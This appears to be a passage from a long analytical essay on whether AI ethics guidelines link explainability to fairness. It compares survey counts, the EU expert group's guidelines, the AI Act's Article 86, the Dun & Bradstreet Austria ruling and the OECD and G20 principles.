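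The preprint and the published article cite the same seven documents for transparency, although they number their references differently. The researchers cite two for transparency in general, the CEPEJ charter on AI in the courts and a framework from the accounting firm PwC. They cite three for providing information, namely Google's principles, a policy paper by the non-profit Internet Society, and the European Group on Ethics statement. They cite the last two, a declaration by data protection authorities and a report that Cédric Villani wrote for the French prime minister, for raising public awareness of existing rights and regulation.

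Some of these are only loosely about explainability. Teaching people their rights does not explain any system to them, and without the two documents on public awareness the count falls to five of the 68, or 7 per cent. "Providing information" might mean explaining a decision or just announcing that a machine made it. If we count only transparency in general, two documents remain, or 3 per cent.

The true figure could also be higher, since the researchers were coding principles and had no reason to cite every link. They did not cite the EU expert group here, although its guidelines are among the 84 and its members ask for explicable decisions so that people can contest them. Adding the guidelines brings the total to eight, or 12 per cent. The Harvard commentary is little help in finding others, because only one of its four clearer cases, the CEPEJ charter, is in the Zurich sample.

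There is some reason to think the researchers did not miss many links, since their discussion of justice cites 64 of the 68 documents for at least one point. Even if they overlooked two links for every one they cited, fewer than a third of the 68 documents would contain a link.

The other citations hint at which claims the seven issuers had in mind. Jobin and colleagues also cite four of the seven (Google, the Internet Society, the European Group on Ethics and the data protection authorities) for appeals or similar legal protections, which would fit the contest claim. They cite PwC for reducing bias and for monitoring, which would fit the detection claim. None of the citations points to the constitutive claim. Two of the seven issuers are companies, whereas no company issued any of the six documents the Harvard team mentioned.

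Issuers who link information to fairness may also mean different things by fairness. Corrêa and colleagues, comparing definitions, note that the Internet Society relates fairness to AI that provides "socio-economic opportunities for all". Information could serve that kind of fairness by telling people what AI can do for them, even if it didn't help anyone detect or challenge a biased decision.

### The same claim under two coding schemes

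Suppose a bank's code makes the contest claim in the sentence "We will give every rejected applicant our reasons so that she can challenge the decision", and says nothing else about fairness. A coder using the Zurich scheme would label the first half of the sentence as transparency and the second half as justice, because "challenge" is one of the labels in the justice group. A coder using the Harvard scheme would label the first half as explainability and the second as the ability to appeal, which belongs to accountability. The Zurich survey would therefore count the code as covering transparency and fairness, while the Harvard survey would count it as covering transparency and accountability.

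Both choices are reasonable, and the issuer may never have considered whether the sentence was about fairness or accountability.

Counting appeals under justice has little effect on the total. Jobin and colleagues cite 14 documents for the possibility of appeal, redress or remedy, and they also cite 12 of these for some other aspect of justice, such as bias, equality or fair access to data. The exceptions are a statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and the ethical framework of AI4People, a European group of experts. On this evidence, moving appeals to another group would lower the count for justice by at most two documents, from 68 to 66.

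The number of links is more sensitive to coding choices. If the four issuers who call for both information and legal protections want the information so that people can appeal, a coder who files appeals under accountability would record those four links there. That would leave three of the seven links to fairness, or 4 per cent of the 68 documents. Two careful teams could therefore agree about every sentence and still report very different numbers of links between explainability and fairness.

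### Larger samples and different thresholds

Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, extended the Zurich survey to 116 documents for a Council of Europe committee. They found transparency in 101 and justice in 97, almost the same shares as in the original survey.

Ienca and Vayena also revised the list of means to justice, which no longer names transparency. It still includes raising public awareness of rights, testing, appeals, technical solutions and wider changes. They instead mention transparent and explainable AI as a way to preserve freedom and autonomy. The new list may just be a shorter summary of the old one, but the omission suggests that the link between transparency and fairness was not prominent enough to keep.

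Ienca and Vayena automated part of this analysis. They turned the Zurich labels into search patterns, translated them into five other languages, and treated a principle as present if its pattern matched at least once. They used the results to compare regions. This method is quick and consistent, but it can count a document because of a single word. "Challenge" is one of the justice labels, so unless they wrote the pattern narrowly, a sentence such as "AI poses new challenges" would count as a call for justice.

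Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, set a much higher threshold. He compared 21 prominent guidelines, or 22 in the published version, and counted an issue as present only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. In the preprint he found fairness in 17 of the 21, transparency in 15 and explainability in 10. That is 48 per cent for explainability, compared with 78 per cent in the Harvard survey.

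Hagendorff also published a grid showing which document covers which issue, so the overlap can be counted directly. Nine of the ten documents that discuss explainability also discuss fairness, as do eight of the eleven that don't. If the two issues were unrelated, an overlap of nine or ten would occur about one time in three. Transparency gives a similar result: 13 of the 15 documents that discuss it also discuss fairness, and chance would produce at least that many about 32 per cent of the time. With only 21 documents, this is a weak test that could miss a moderate association. But unlike the claim about 26 of 28 documents, it takes into account how often documents that don't discuss explainability discuss fairness.

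His grid marks Google's principles for fairness but not for transparency or explainability, although Jobin and colleagues cite the same company for providing information as a means to justice. An issuer can link two principles in a single sentence, and a coder who ignores isolated mentions may miss it.

Hagendorff argues that accountability, privacy, fairness and explainability are among the most frequent principles because engineers can develop technical fixes for them. If he is right, fairness and explainability often appear together because both suit the skills of the people who write guidelines.

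Corrêa and colleagues made the largest of these counts, coding 200 documents and sorting their contents into 17 principles. Team members each read a share of the documents, and one person then reviewed all the results for consistency. The team merged explainability and auditability with transparency, and fairness with justice, equity and non-discrimination. Transparency appears in 165 documents and justice in 151.

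| Survey | Documents | Transparency | Justice or fairness | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 73 (87%) | 68 (81%) | 57 to 68 | 59 |
| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 101 (87%) | 97 (84%) | 82 to 97 | 84 |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 15 (71%) | 17 (81%) | 13 | 12 |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 165 (82.5%) | 151 (75.5%) | 116 to 151 | 125 |

In the 200 documents, fairness was among the most cited principles in 2014, while transparency was not in the top ten. By 2018 transparency had become the dominant principle. The sample has few documents from the early years, since almost two thirds date from 2017 to 2019. Still, if issuers had generally thought fairness required explanations, we would expect fairness and transparency to have become more prominent together.

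Corrêa and colleagues recorded how each document describes each principle and released the data, so a researcher could search the 165 descriptions of transparency for mentions of fairness. The descriptions may not be close enough to the originals for this, because the team paraphrased them, according to their 2022 preprint. The article quotes two in full, and neither mentions fairness. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, speaks of people's right to know, and PwC wants to "instill trust in AI systems".

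*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) instead counts keywords in the principles of 100 documents and websites. It records 521 occurrences of 33 keywords in 29 countries. Transparency, explainability and interpretability are separate keywords, as are fairness, justice, equity, bias and non-discrimination. Contestability is also a separate keyword, so the contest claim could be counted there as well as under justice or accountability.

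Counting the words separately shows differences between countries. Tidjon and Khomh found transparency in 13 of the 14 European places they list but fairness in only nine, and in Asia they found transparency in eight places and fairness in four. Some gaps come from differences in vocabulary. India has no entry for fairness, yet the Indian principles in their sample include equality and non-discrimination. Japan has none either, although the Japanese council's 2019 principles include the heading "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". The sample may have omitted that text, or the search may have missed it.

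### Where the documents come from

The combined share of the United States and the United Kingdom has hardly changed as the samples have grown. The two countries issued 40 per cent of the documents in the Zurich survey, 41 per cent of those that Ienca and Vayena collected, and 41 per cent of the 200 that Corrêa and colleagues coded. They also account for 42 per cent of the keywords that Tidjon and Khomh found.

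African documents are almost absent from these surveys. Apart from documents by international organisations, neither Zurich sample contains any from an African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues found one from Africa and seven from Latin America. Tidjon and Khomh also had only one African document, from the South African institute Research ICT Africa. It asks for "fair and socially-responsible AI" but does not list transparency among its six principles. One text can't represent a continent, but the pairing of fairness with transparency that is common in European and American documents may be less common elsewhere.

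Corrêa and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to their own methods. They could read only five languages, had no representative database, and searched for guidelines. The same debate may take place in other forms, such as data protection laws, which 17 of the 55 African Union states had. They also note that China published 102,161 papers on AI in 2019 and the United States 74,386, but Chinese issuers account for 5.5 per cent of the sample and American ones for 29 per cent.

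The samples also overlap. Ienca and Vayena began with existing lists, including those from the Zurich and Harvard surveys, and Corrêa and colleagues began with two public collections, one of them AlgorithmWatch's. So many prominent texts must appear in several counts. The agreement between the surveys is useful because it shows that different coders reach similar totals, but the surveys are not four separate samples of world opinion.

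Governments and companies are the two largest groups in both samples, with roughly equal shares. The Zurich survey includes 19 documents from companies and 18 from government agencies, but only one from a federation of trade unions. In the sample of 200, governments and companies each account for 24 per cent.

The mix of sectors in a sample affects the ranking because sectors emphasise different principles. Corrêa and colleagues found that governments cited transparency most often, in 89.5 per cent of their documents, while campaign groups most often cited fairness (88.2 per cent) and companies reliability (87.5 per cent). In a sample with more campaign groups, fairness would probably have ranked ahead of transparency.

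The sectors also mean different things by the same words. According to Ienca and Vayena, companies tend to reduce transparency to technical methods of explaining a model, whereas public bodies such as data protection authorities emphasise audits. Concerns about discrimination are less common in company documents than in those of governments and universities.

### Surveys since 2024

More recent studies have tried new methods, including automated ones, but the four below did not code whether an issuer connects explainability with fairness.

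*A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) coded passages instead of only recording whether a principle was present. It took one government-backed document from each of ten leading AI countries and extracted everything the document says about transparency or explainability. Nine of the ten extracts are under 200 words long. Two people coded the extracts separately and then agreed on a common list of codes. The codes fell into two themes, neither of which was fairness. One was the needs of developers, such as cost and technical feasibility, and the other was the needs of users, such as clarity and privacy.

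One passage that Hooper and Lunn quote does mention bias. Under a British government framework, a diverse team should scrutinise explanations "to avoid bias and group speak". The drafters are concerned that the explanations themselves might be biased, and do not say that an explanation could reveal bias in the system. A search for passages that mention both explanations and bias would find this one, but only a reader would notice that it does not make that claim.

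*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere, reports correlations between principles. The three highest are between privacy and fairness (0.85), transparency and accountability (0.72), and human oversight and fairness (0.65). The pairing of transparency and fairness is not among them. The paper describes correlated principles as "interconnected", but a correlation of 0.85 does not show that AI has to protect privacy in order to be fair.

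*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises several earlier counts, whose results depend on how each researcher set up the categories. In a 2022 study of 70 guidelines, Franzke found that transparency, privacy and accountability were the most dominant principles, with fairness outside the top three. Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters studied 47 guidelines in 2023, but they chose their four principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) in advance, so their study would naturally report on both fairness and transparency.

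Language models now make it practical to code far more text. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) studied the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents. Two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, judged whether each section of a file concerned ethics and which of eight principles it involved, and copied out the words that supported each choice. The researchers used a sample of 1,055 files to check the judgments of relevance and improve the models' instructions, then separately assessed whether the models had assigned the right principles.

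These files are not principles documents, and the researchers coded whether principles were present. But the method would suit a count of links between explainability and fairness. A model could quote each passage in which an issuer gives fairness as a reason for explaining a system, and classify the reason as detecting discrimination, contesting a decision or treating people fairly by giving them reasons. People could then check the quotations, including cases like the British one, where the wording matches but the claim is different.

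## The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain an explicit link between explainability and fairness that the Zurich researchers did not cite. The Commission published the guidelines, but an independent expert group wrote them. Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The experts released a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

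The voluntary guidelines start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The experts derive seven requirements from these principles for people who build or use AI, and add a list of questions for checking whether a system meets the requirements.

### The link in the fairness principle

According to the experts, the substantive side of fairness covers the distribution of benefits and costs and freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation. The procedural side is people's ability to contest decisions made by AI systems or the humans who operate them, and to seek effective redress. For that to be possible, they write, whoever is accountable for a decision must be identifiable, and "the decision-making processes should be explicable".

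This is the contest claim. The experts treat the ability to contest a decision as part of fairness, and explanation only as a means to it. Under the experts' sentence alone, a bank would have little reason to explain a refusal that no appeal could overturn. The claim is easy to mistake for the constitutive claim because the experts state it as part of their definition of fairness.

Under the principle of fairness, the expert group wrote that the party accountable for a decision "must" be identifiable but that the decision-making process "should" be explicable, which makes explicability a recommendation. Under the separate principle of explicability, the group asked for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that can be explained to people as far as possible. It stated the reason more firmly: "Without such information, a decision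 cannot be duly contested."

The experts do not forbid the use of every system whose decisions cannot be explained, and their limits on explicability rule out such a ban. Taken together, though, these passages seem to imply one. The experts write that AI systems must be fair, that fairness includes the ability to contest decisions, and that nobody can properly contest a decision without such information.

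### The limits on explicability

The experts accept that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs led to it. They call such models "black boxes" and do not forbid them. When organisations cannot explain an output, they may have to use other measures, such as keeping records that let people trace a decision, allowing audits and being open about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

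How much explicability people need depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The experts contrast poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that assesses whether to parole a convicted offender. Where an AI system significantly affects people's lives, they say, people should be able to demand a suitable and timely explanation that they can follow. They also allow for a trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

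The guidelines are consistent if "such information" means more than the reasons for a single output. A bank with a black-box model could still tell a rejected applicant which of her records it used, how accurate the model is and who can review the refusal. If one of those records is a debt that belongs to someone else, she can dispute it. But she could not find out whether that debt affected the decision, or argue that the model gives too much weight to part-time work. The substitutes therefore support only some challenges, and the experts do not say how much a person must be able to challenge before the process counts as fair.

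The experts write much less about detecting discrimination. Under the requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, they mainly want developers to remove bias when collecting data. They add that oversight processes could counteract bias in a system's design by examining its purpose, constraints and decisions "in a clear and transparent manner". This comes close to the claim that explainability helps detect discrimination, but the experts are describing transparent oversight and do not mention explaining individual decisions.

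The seven requirements also split up the claim about contesting decisions. In the European Commission's summary, explanations come under transparency, bias under non-discrimination and fairness, and redress under accountability. A developer who started from the requirements would find all three topics but could miss the sentence that connects them. The Harvard team followed the same division when it filed the passage under accountability. In July 2020, after a trial that ran until December 2019, the group published a longer checklist for self-assessment. In the checklist, the experts again gave contesting decisions as a purpose of explanation, but under transparency.

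### Explicability as the principle that enables the others

The expert group took much of its list from the European forum AI4People, whose framework appeared in 2018 with 20 recommendations to the Commission. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) explain the reasoning behind the framework and report that the guidelines "largely adopted" it. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's expert group, and Cowls was AI4People's rapporteur.

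Floridi and Cowls compared 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a code proposed by a committee of the House of Lords. Most fitted the four principles commonly used in medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. These four did not cover a requirement that appeared in all six documents under various names, that people be able to understand AI and hold someone responsible for it. Floridi and Cowls made this a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

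They call explicability "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw" because they think the other four principles depend on it. People must understand AI's effects to know whether it does good or harm. People must also know how AI would act in their place to decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision to it. And for AI to be just, people must know whom to hold accountable for a serious negative outcome, which requires understanding why it happened.

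The step to justice explicitly links explainability to fairness, but it doesn't match the detection claim, because it starts from a bad outcome that somebody has already noticed. It is closer to the contest claim, though the person using the explanation could equally be a judge or regulator assigning blame or an applicant disputing a refusal. The detection claim fits better under non-maleficence, where people need to understand the harm that AI is actually doing. The Zurich survey found that many issuers count discrimination as a harm.

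The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had the same five principles as AI4People. Its paragraph on justice called for effective redress but did not connect redress with explicability, which the group presented mainly as a precondition for informed consent. By April 2019 the group had dropped beneficence as a separate principle, renamed justice as fairness, divided it into two sides and added the sentence about explicable processes. The general idea that explicability serves justice therefore came from AI4People, and the group added the specific claim about contesting decisions to the fairness principle during the final revision.

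Floridi and Cowls find explicability in AI4People, the guidelines and the later OECD recommendation, but they also say that each influenced the next, so the three are not independent evidence of agreement.

### Whether explicability is a principle at all

Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?* that it should not. They agree that explainability is a key demand and that AI makes it newly important. But they regard it as an epistemic requirement, meaning something people need to know in order to apply ethical principles, and as a demand that follows from those principles. They argue that adding it would make the list of principles philosophically inconsistent, because the list would then include a means of applying the principles.

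Medical ethics offers some support for this view. Doctors must explain a treatment before a patient agrees to it, but the usual list of principles in medical ethics doesn't include explanation. The duty to explain follows from respect for the patient's autonomy.

The objection applies better to the intelligibility half of explicability than to the accountability half. Intelligibility is a matter of knowledge, but accountability also requires someone to answer for the result, and a person could know exactly how a system works without anyone taking responsibility for it. This matters less in the guidelines, because the experts treat the need for an identifiable accountable party as separate from the need for an explicable process.

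The dispute over whether explicability is an ethical principle matters little for its link with fairness. Floridi and Cowls hold that justice depends on explicability, while Cortese and colleagues hold that ethical principles, including justice, give rise to the demand for explainability. Even if the expert group removed explicability from its four principles, the guidelines would still call for explicable processes under fairness.

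The dispute matters when explainability conflicts with something else. Suppose a hospital can choose between two programs for reading scans, and the more accurate one cannot explain its results. If explainability is a principle in its own right, choosing that program has an ethical drawback even if no patient is worse off. If it is derived from other principles, the hospital has to ask what an explanation would have done for a patient's autonomy, safety or fair treatment. If it would have done nothing, the lack of one is not a drawback. The experts list explicability as a principle but treat it much as Cortese and colleagues recommend, since they let the need for it vary with the consequences of error and accept substitutes for explanation.

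It also affects counts of how many documents require explainability. If explainability is derived from other principles, a document may require it without giving it a heading, because the issuer wants people to be able to contest decisions. A survey that looks for explainability as a separate principle would miss such a document.

Calling explainability a requirement for applying the principles can also be an overstatement. If explanations are required for the sake of fairness, the requirement is only as strong as the need for them in each case. People more clearly need an explanation to contest a refusal than to notice an unequal result.

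### The guidelines in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the guidelines in recital 27, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties itself. The lawmakers restate the guidelines' seven requirements as "seven non-binding ethical principles" and leave out the original four principles, which included explicability. Explainability appears as part of transparency, along with telling people about their rights. Fairness is described as involving diverse people, promoting equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity, and avoiding unlawful discrimination and bias. The lawmakers omit the procedural side of fairness and list accountability without describing it.

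Recital 27 of the AI Act therefore mentions both explainability and fairness but does not explicitly link them. A reader who knew the guidelines only from the Act would not learn that the experts considered contesting a decision part of fairness, or that they wanted processes to be explicable so that people could contest decisions.

### The right to explanation in Article 86

The claim about contesting decisions reappears in the binding part of the Act. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, if its decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal effects or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes most credit scoring and many uses in hiring. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover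 the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not include a right to have a decision changed. But lawmakers placed it among the Act's remedies, next to the right to lodge a complaint, and wrote in recital 171 that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which reflects the claim that explanations help people contest decisions. Non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights that can entitle a person to ask for an explanation. A woman who suspects that a bank marked her down because of her sex could ask for one, but she would learn only about her own refusal, not about how the bank treats women in general.

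Article 86 is stronger than the guidelines because it legally requires deployers to answer requests for an explanation. But the bank does not have to show that it can explain its decisions before it starts using the system, so explainability is not a condition of use.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August as planned, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set duties for their providers and users will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. This postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of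 legislation, contains no amendment to it, so the right has formally applied since August.

Article 86 probably has no practical effect before December 2027, for two reasons. First, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is among those postponed, though a lawyer could reply that the annex itself already lists them. The second reason is harder to argue against. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Every credit-scoring system in use today is already on the market. A bank that keeps its present model unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027, though public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whatever the age of their systems.

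The postponed part of the Act also includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. Even on the most generous reading of Article 86, a rejected applicant could have a right to an explanation without anyone having to tell her that an AI system was involved.

### The Court's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Until then, most people seeking an explanation in the EU will have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Where an organisation makes a significant decision by purely automated means, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, in most cases, to contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so the GDPR takes precedence where the two overlap. Article 86 extends the right to decisions that a human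 makes based on the system's output.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles essay on the case and its aftermath, describes how it began. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells such ratings. An Austrian court found that the firm had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic nor adequately explained why it could not.

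The Court of Justice held that the firm had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because few people could understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The bank in the loan example does this when it mentions the 40 per cent debt level.

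The Court also dealt with trade secrets, which companies often cite as a reason for disclosing little. A firm cannot refuse to disclose information simply by calling it secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

The judges based the right to an explanation on the rights to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they reasoned people could not fully use without understanding the reasons for the decision. The expert group's sentence about information and contesting makes almost the same argument, but the ruling gives it legal force. The ruling does not depend on discrimination, which CK did not need to allege. The preamble to the GDPR mentions an explanation in connection with challenging a decision, and separately states that organisations should prevent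 discriminatory effects through suitable statistical procedures and safeguards.

### How EU law looks for discrimination

EU lawmakers rely mainly on authorities and data to detect discrimination. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, "including the right to non-discrimination", can obtain documentation about AI systems when they need it for their work. They request it from the national authority that supervises AI products, which must get it from the company if necessary. The article applies the claim that explanations help detect discrimination, but it gives documents to officials rather than explanations to the people affected. Much of that documentation will exist only once the postponed duties apply.

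The Omnibus also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that lawmakers added that nobody is obliged to do so. A bank using this power would compare results between groups, which does not require explaining individual decisions.

Kirat and colleagues find that an initial case of discrimination is easier to argue in European courts than in the United States. European courts can also hold an organisation's failure to explain its decisions against it. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, employees of the Danish company could not tell how the employer had set their wages. The Court of Justice held that if women's average pay was lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. In the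 *Meister* case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected job applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired somebody else, but that a refusal to disclose any information can count as evidence of discrimination.

These two rulings connect transparency with non-discrimination more closely than either Article 86 or *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does. However, the connection differs from the detection claim, because the claimant doesn't need the explanation to find the unequal result, and an employer that has none to offer risks losing the case.

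### Who has to do the contesting

Critics of the claim that explanations help people contest decisions object that this leaves the work to the person who lost out. That person has to learn that software was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it, find an error and persuade somebody to reverse the decision. Each step takes time and knowledge, and people whom a bank or an employer has turned away often have little money for a dispute. CK's case went through the Austrian courts and on to the EU Court of Justice over a contract worth ten euros a month, and few people would do the same.

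Contesting decisions is also a poor way to find discrimination, since a group could be treated worse for years while each member received an explanation that seemed reasonable. An explanation also does not always reveal whether there is anything to contest. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany showed in 2026 that people cannot learn from the most popular explanation methods whether the decisions about them were wrong.

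*Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a related criticism of the academic debate. It argues that focusing only on individual rights overlooks the responsibility of controllers, the organisations that decide how to use personal data. Controllers are accountable for the outcome whether or not anyone complains, and they should not be able to use their algorithms as an excuse.

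The same article contains the best reply to the critics. An organisation can explain a decision only if it knows the rules by which its system decides, so it has to build the system with the duty to explain in mind, before any customer complains. That work benefits even people who never ask for an explanation. A single case can also help many others, as CK's did when the Court set a standard for every firm in the EU that makes such decisions. The expert group did not expect people to act alone. It paired redress with audits, and in a footnote to its definition of procedural fairness it mentioned workers' right to join a trade union.

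The reply is a convincing defence of the contest claim, because a person who wants to challenge a decision still needs to know the reasons for it. It is a weaker defence of contestation as the main protection against discrimination, for which audits and comparisons between groups are better suited. It also assumes that organisations expect enough requests, or enough scrutiny from regulators, to prepare for them. A bank that receives three requests a year can have a clerk answer each with a plausible letter without examining its model.

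## The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts

The EU expert group included its claim about contesting decisions in its definition of fairness. The OECD and UNESCO texts, the two intergovernmental texts with the widest support, contain much the same claim, but it appears under transparency. Whether they link explainability to fairness depends on whether the chance to contest a decision is part of fairness even when the issuer does not call it that.

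### The OECD principles of 2019

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups prepared it in four meetings, and ministers adopted it in May 2019. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments.

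The OECD covers fairness in principle 1.2, titled "Human-centred values and fairness" in the 2019 wording. It asks organisations to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. It lists fairness as an example of these values, along with freedom, privacy, non-discrimination, social justice and labour rights, but does not define fairness. To protect these values, the OECD says organisations should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", meaning that a person can step in and decide.

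The OECD's principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability, covers information for people affected by AI systems. This information should help them gain a general understanding of AI systems, know when they are dealing with one, understand its results, and challenge a result that harms them. To make such challenges possible, the OECD wanted organisations to give "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind the result.

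The OECD principle rests on the contest claim, that people should get explanations so that they can challenge decisions. A bank that followed it would tell a rejected loan applicant that her debts were too high for her income, and roughly how the software weighed them, so that she could dispute the refusal. The EU expert group also said that being able to dispute a decision is part of fair treatment. The OECD did not make that connection to fairness.

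The first of two arguments for reading the missing step into the text is that the OECD calls the five principles "complementary" and wants readers to consider them as a whole. But that statement applies equally to every pair of principles, so it is no better evidence for a link between explainability and fairness than for one between explainability and economic growth.

The other, better argument is that a successful appeal needs both information about the decision and a person with the power to reverse it. The OECD covers the information in Principle 1.3 and the person in Principle 1.2, among the safeguards for fairness and other values. Together, these two requirements come close to the expert group's procedural fairness. The OECD's drafters may have intended this link, but they did not state it.

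The OECD's later commentary doesn't connect explainability to fairness either. Its rationale for principle 1.2 lists several measures for promoting human-centred values and fairness (human rights impact assessments, human rights due diligence, a "human in the loop", codes of conduct, and quality labels), but explanations are not among them. The rationale in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* does not contain the word "fairness".

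That second rationale still bears on fairness where it suggests that an organisation might explain "why similar-looking circumstances generated a different outcome". If a bank lends to only one of two applicants with the same income and debts, an explanation would either identify a relevant difference between them or show that there was none. Treating like cases alike is a basic idea of fairness, so this is a small version of the detection claim. But the OECD offers this kind of explanation as one option among several, and does not say what the comparison is for.

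The 2019 text also comes close to the detection claim in its principle on robustness, security and safety. The OECD asks organisations to keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's results. The next paragraph lists bias among the risks that organisations should manage, but the text does not say that the records would help anyone find bias.

The OECD gives several reasons for not insisting on explanations in every case. A developer may have to cut the number of variables in a model until people can follow it, which can make the model less accurate. Explanations can also threaten privacy or security, and the extra cost falls hardest on small companies.

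### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. In May 2024 it revised several of its AI principles, including those covering fairness and explainability.

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of principle 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Names the rule of law first, then "human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy" |
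| Information for understanding a result | Content not specified | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Information for challenging a result | Plain information on the factors and logic behind it | Content not specified |

In 2019, the fourth purpose was to let people challenge a result based on a plain account of its factors and logic. That account now falls under the third purpose, helping people understand the result, and organisations need to provide it only where it is feasible and useful. For the fourth purpose, they should provide whatever information enables people to challenge the result.

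This weakens the contest claim in one respect, because the OECD no longer says that people need the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it. A bank could tell the applicant which records it used and where to send a complaint, and argue that this was enough. She could then correct a wrong record but not question how the model weighed the rest, as with the substitutes that the EU expert group accepts for black-box models.

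In another respect the new wording is stricter, because "where feasible and useful" applies only to information meant to help people understand an output. A bank whose model nobody can explain still has to give the applicant the information she needs to challenge the decision, subject to the general proviso that information should suit the context and the state of the art. If she cannot challenge it effectively without the reasons, the bank arguably has to provide them or use a different model. The OECD says only that the change clarifies what information organisations should provide.

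The OECD's revision did not link fairness and explanation more closely. It moved traceability and risk management to the principle of accountability, which now lists "harmful bias" among the risks. The paragraphs on records and bias are still adjacent, with no stated connection.

### The G20's copy

In June 2019, a month after ministers adopted the OECD text, the G20 (2019), a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union, issued AI Principles. They are the OECD's five principles word for word, apart from American spellings such as "human-centered" and "labor". According to a footnote, the annex containing them "draws from the OECD principles and recommendations". The G20 supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments.

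Fjeld and colleagues nevertheless counted the OECD and G20 texts as two of their 36 documents. This makes almost no difference for the common principles. Without the G20 copy, explainability would appear in 27 of 35 documents instead of 28 of 36, or 77 per cent instead of 78.

Copied text inflates a count more when the feature counted is rare. The Harvard commentary contains four fairly clear links between explainability and fairness. If contesting a decision counts as part of fairness, the OECD and G20 texts bring the total to six, but the G20 passage is a copy of the OECD's.

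Copies also distort tests of whether two principles go together, because these tests treat each document as a separate decision. Suppose three of six documents contain both explainability and fairness, and the other three contain neither. If the principles were unrelated, a split this neat would occur one time in 20. If another organisation then reissues all six documents under its own name, the calculated probability falls to one in 924, although nobody has made a new decision about which principles belong together.

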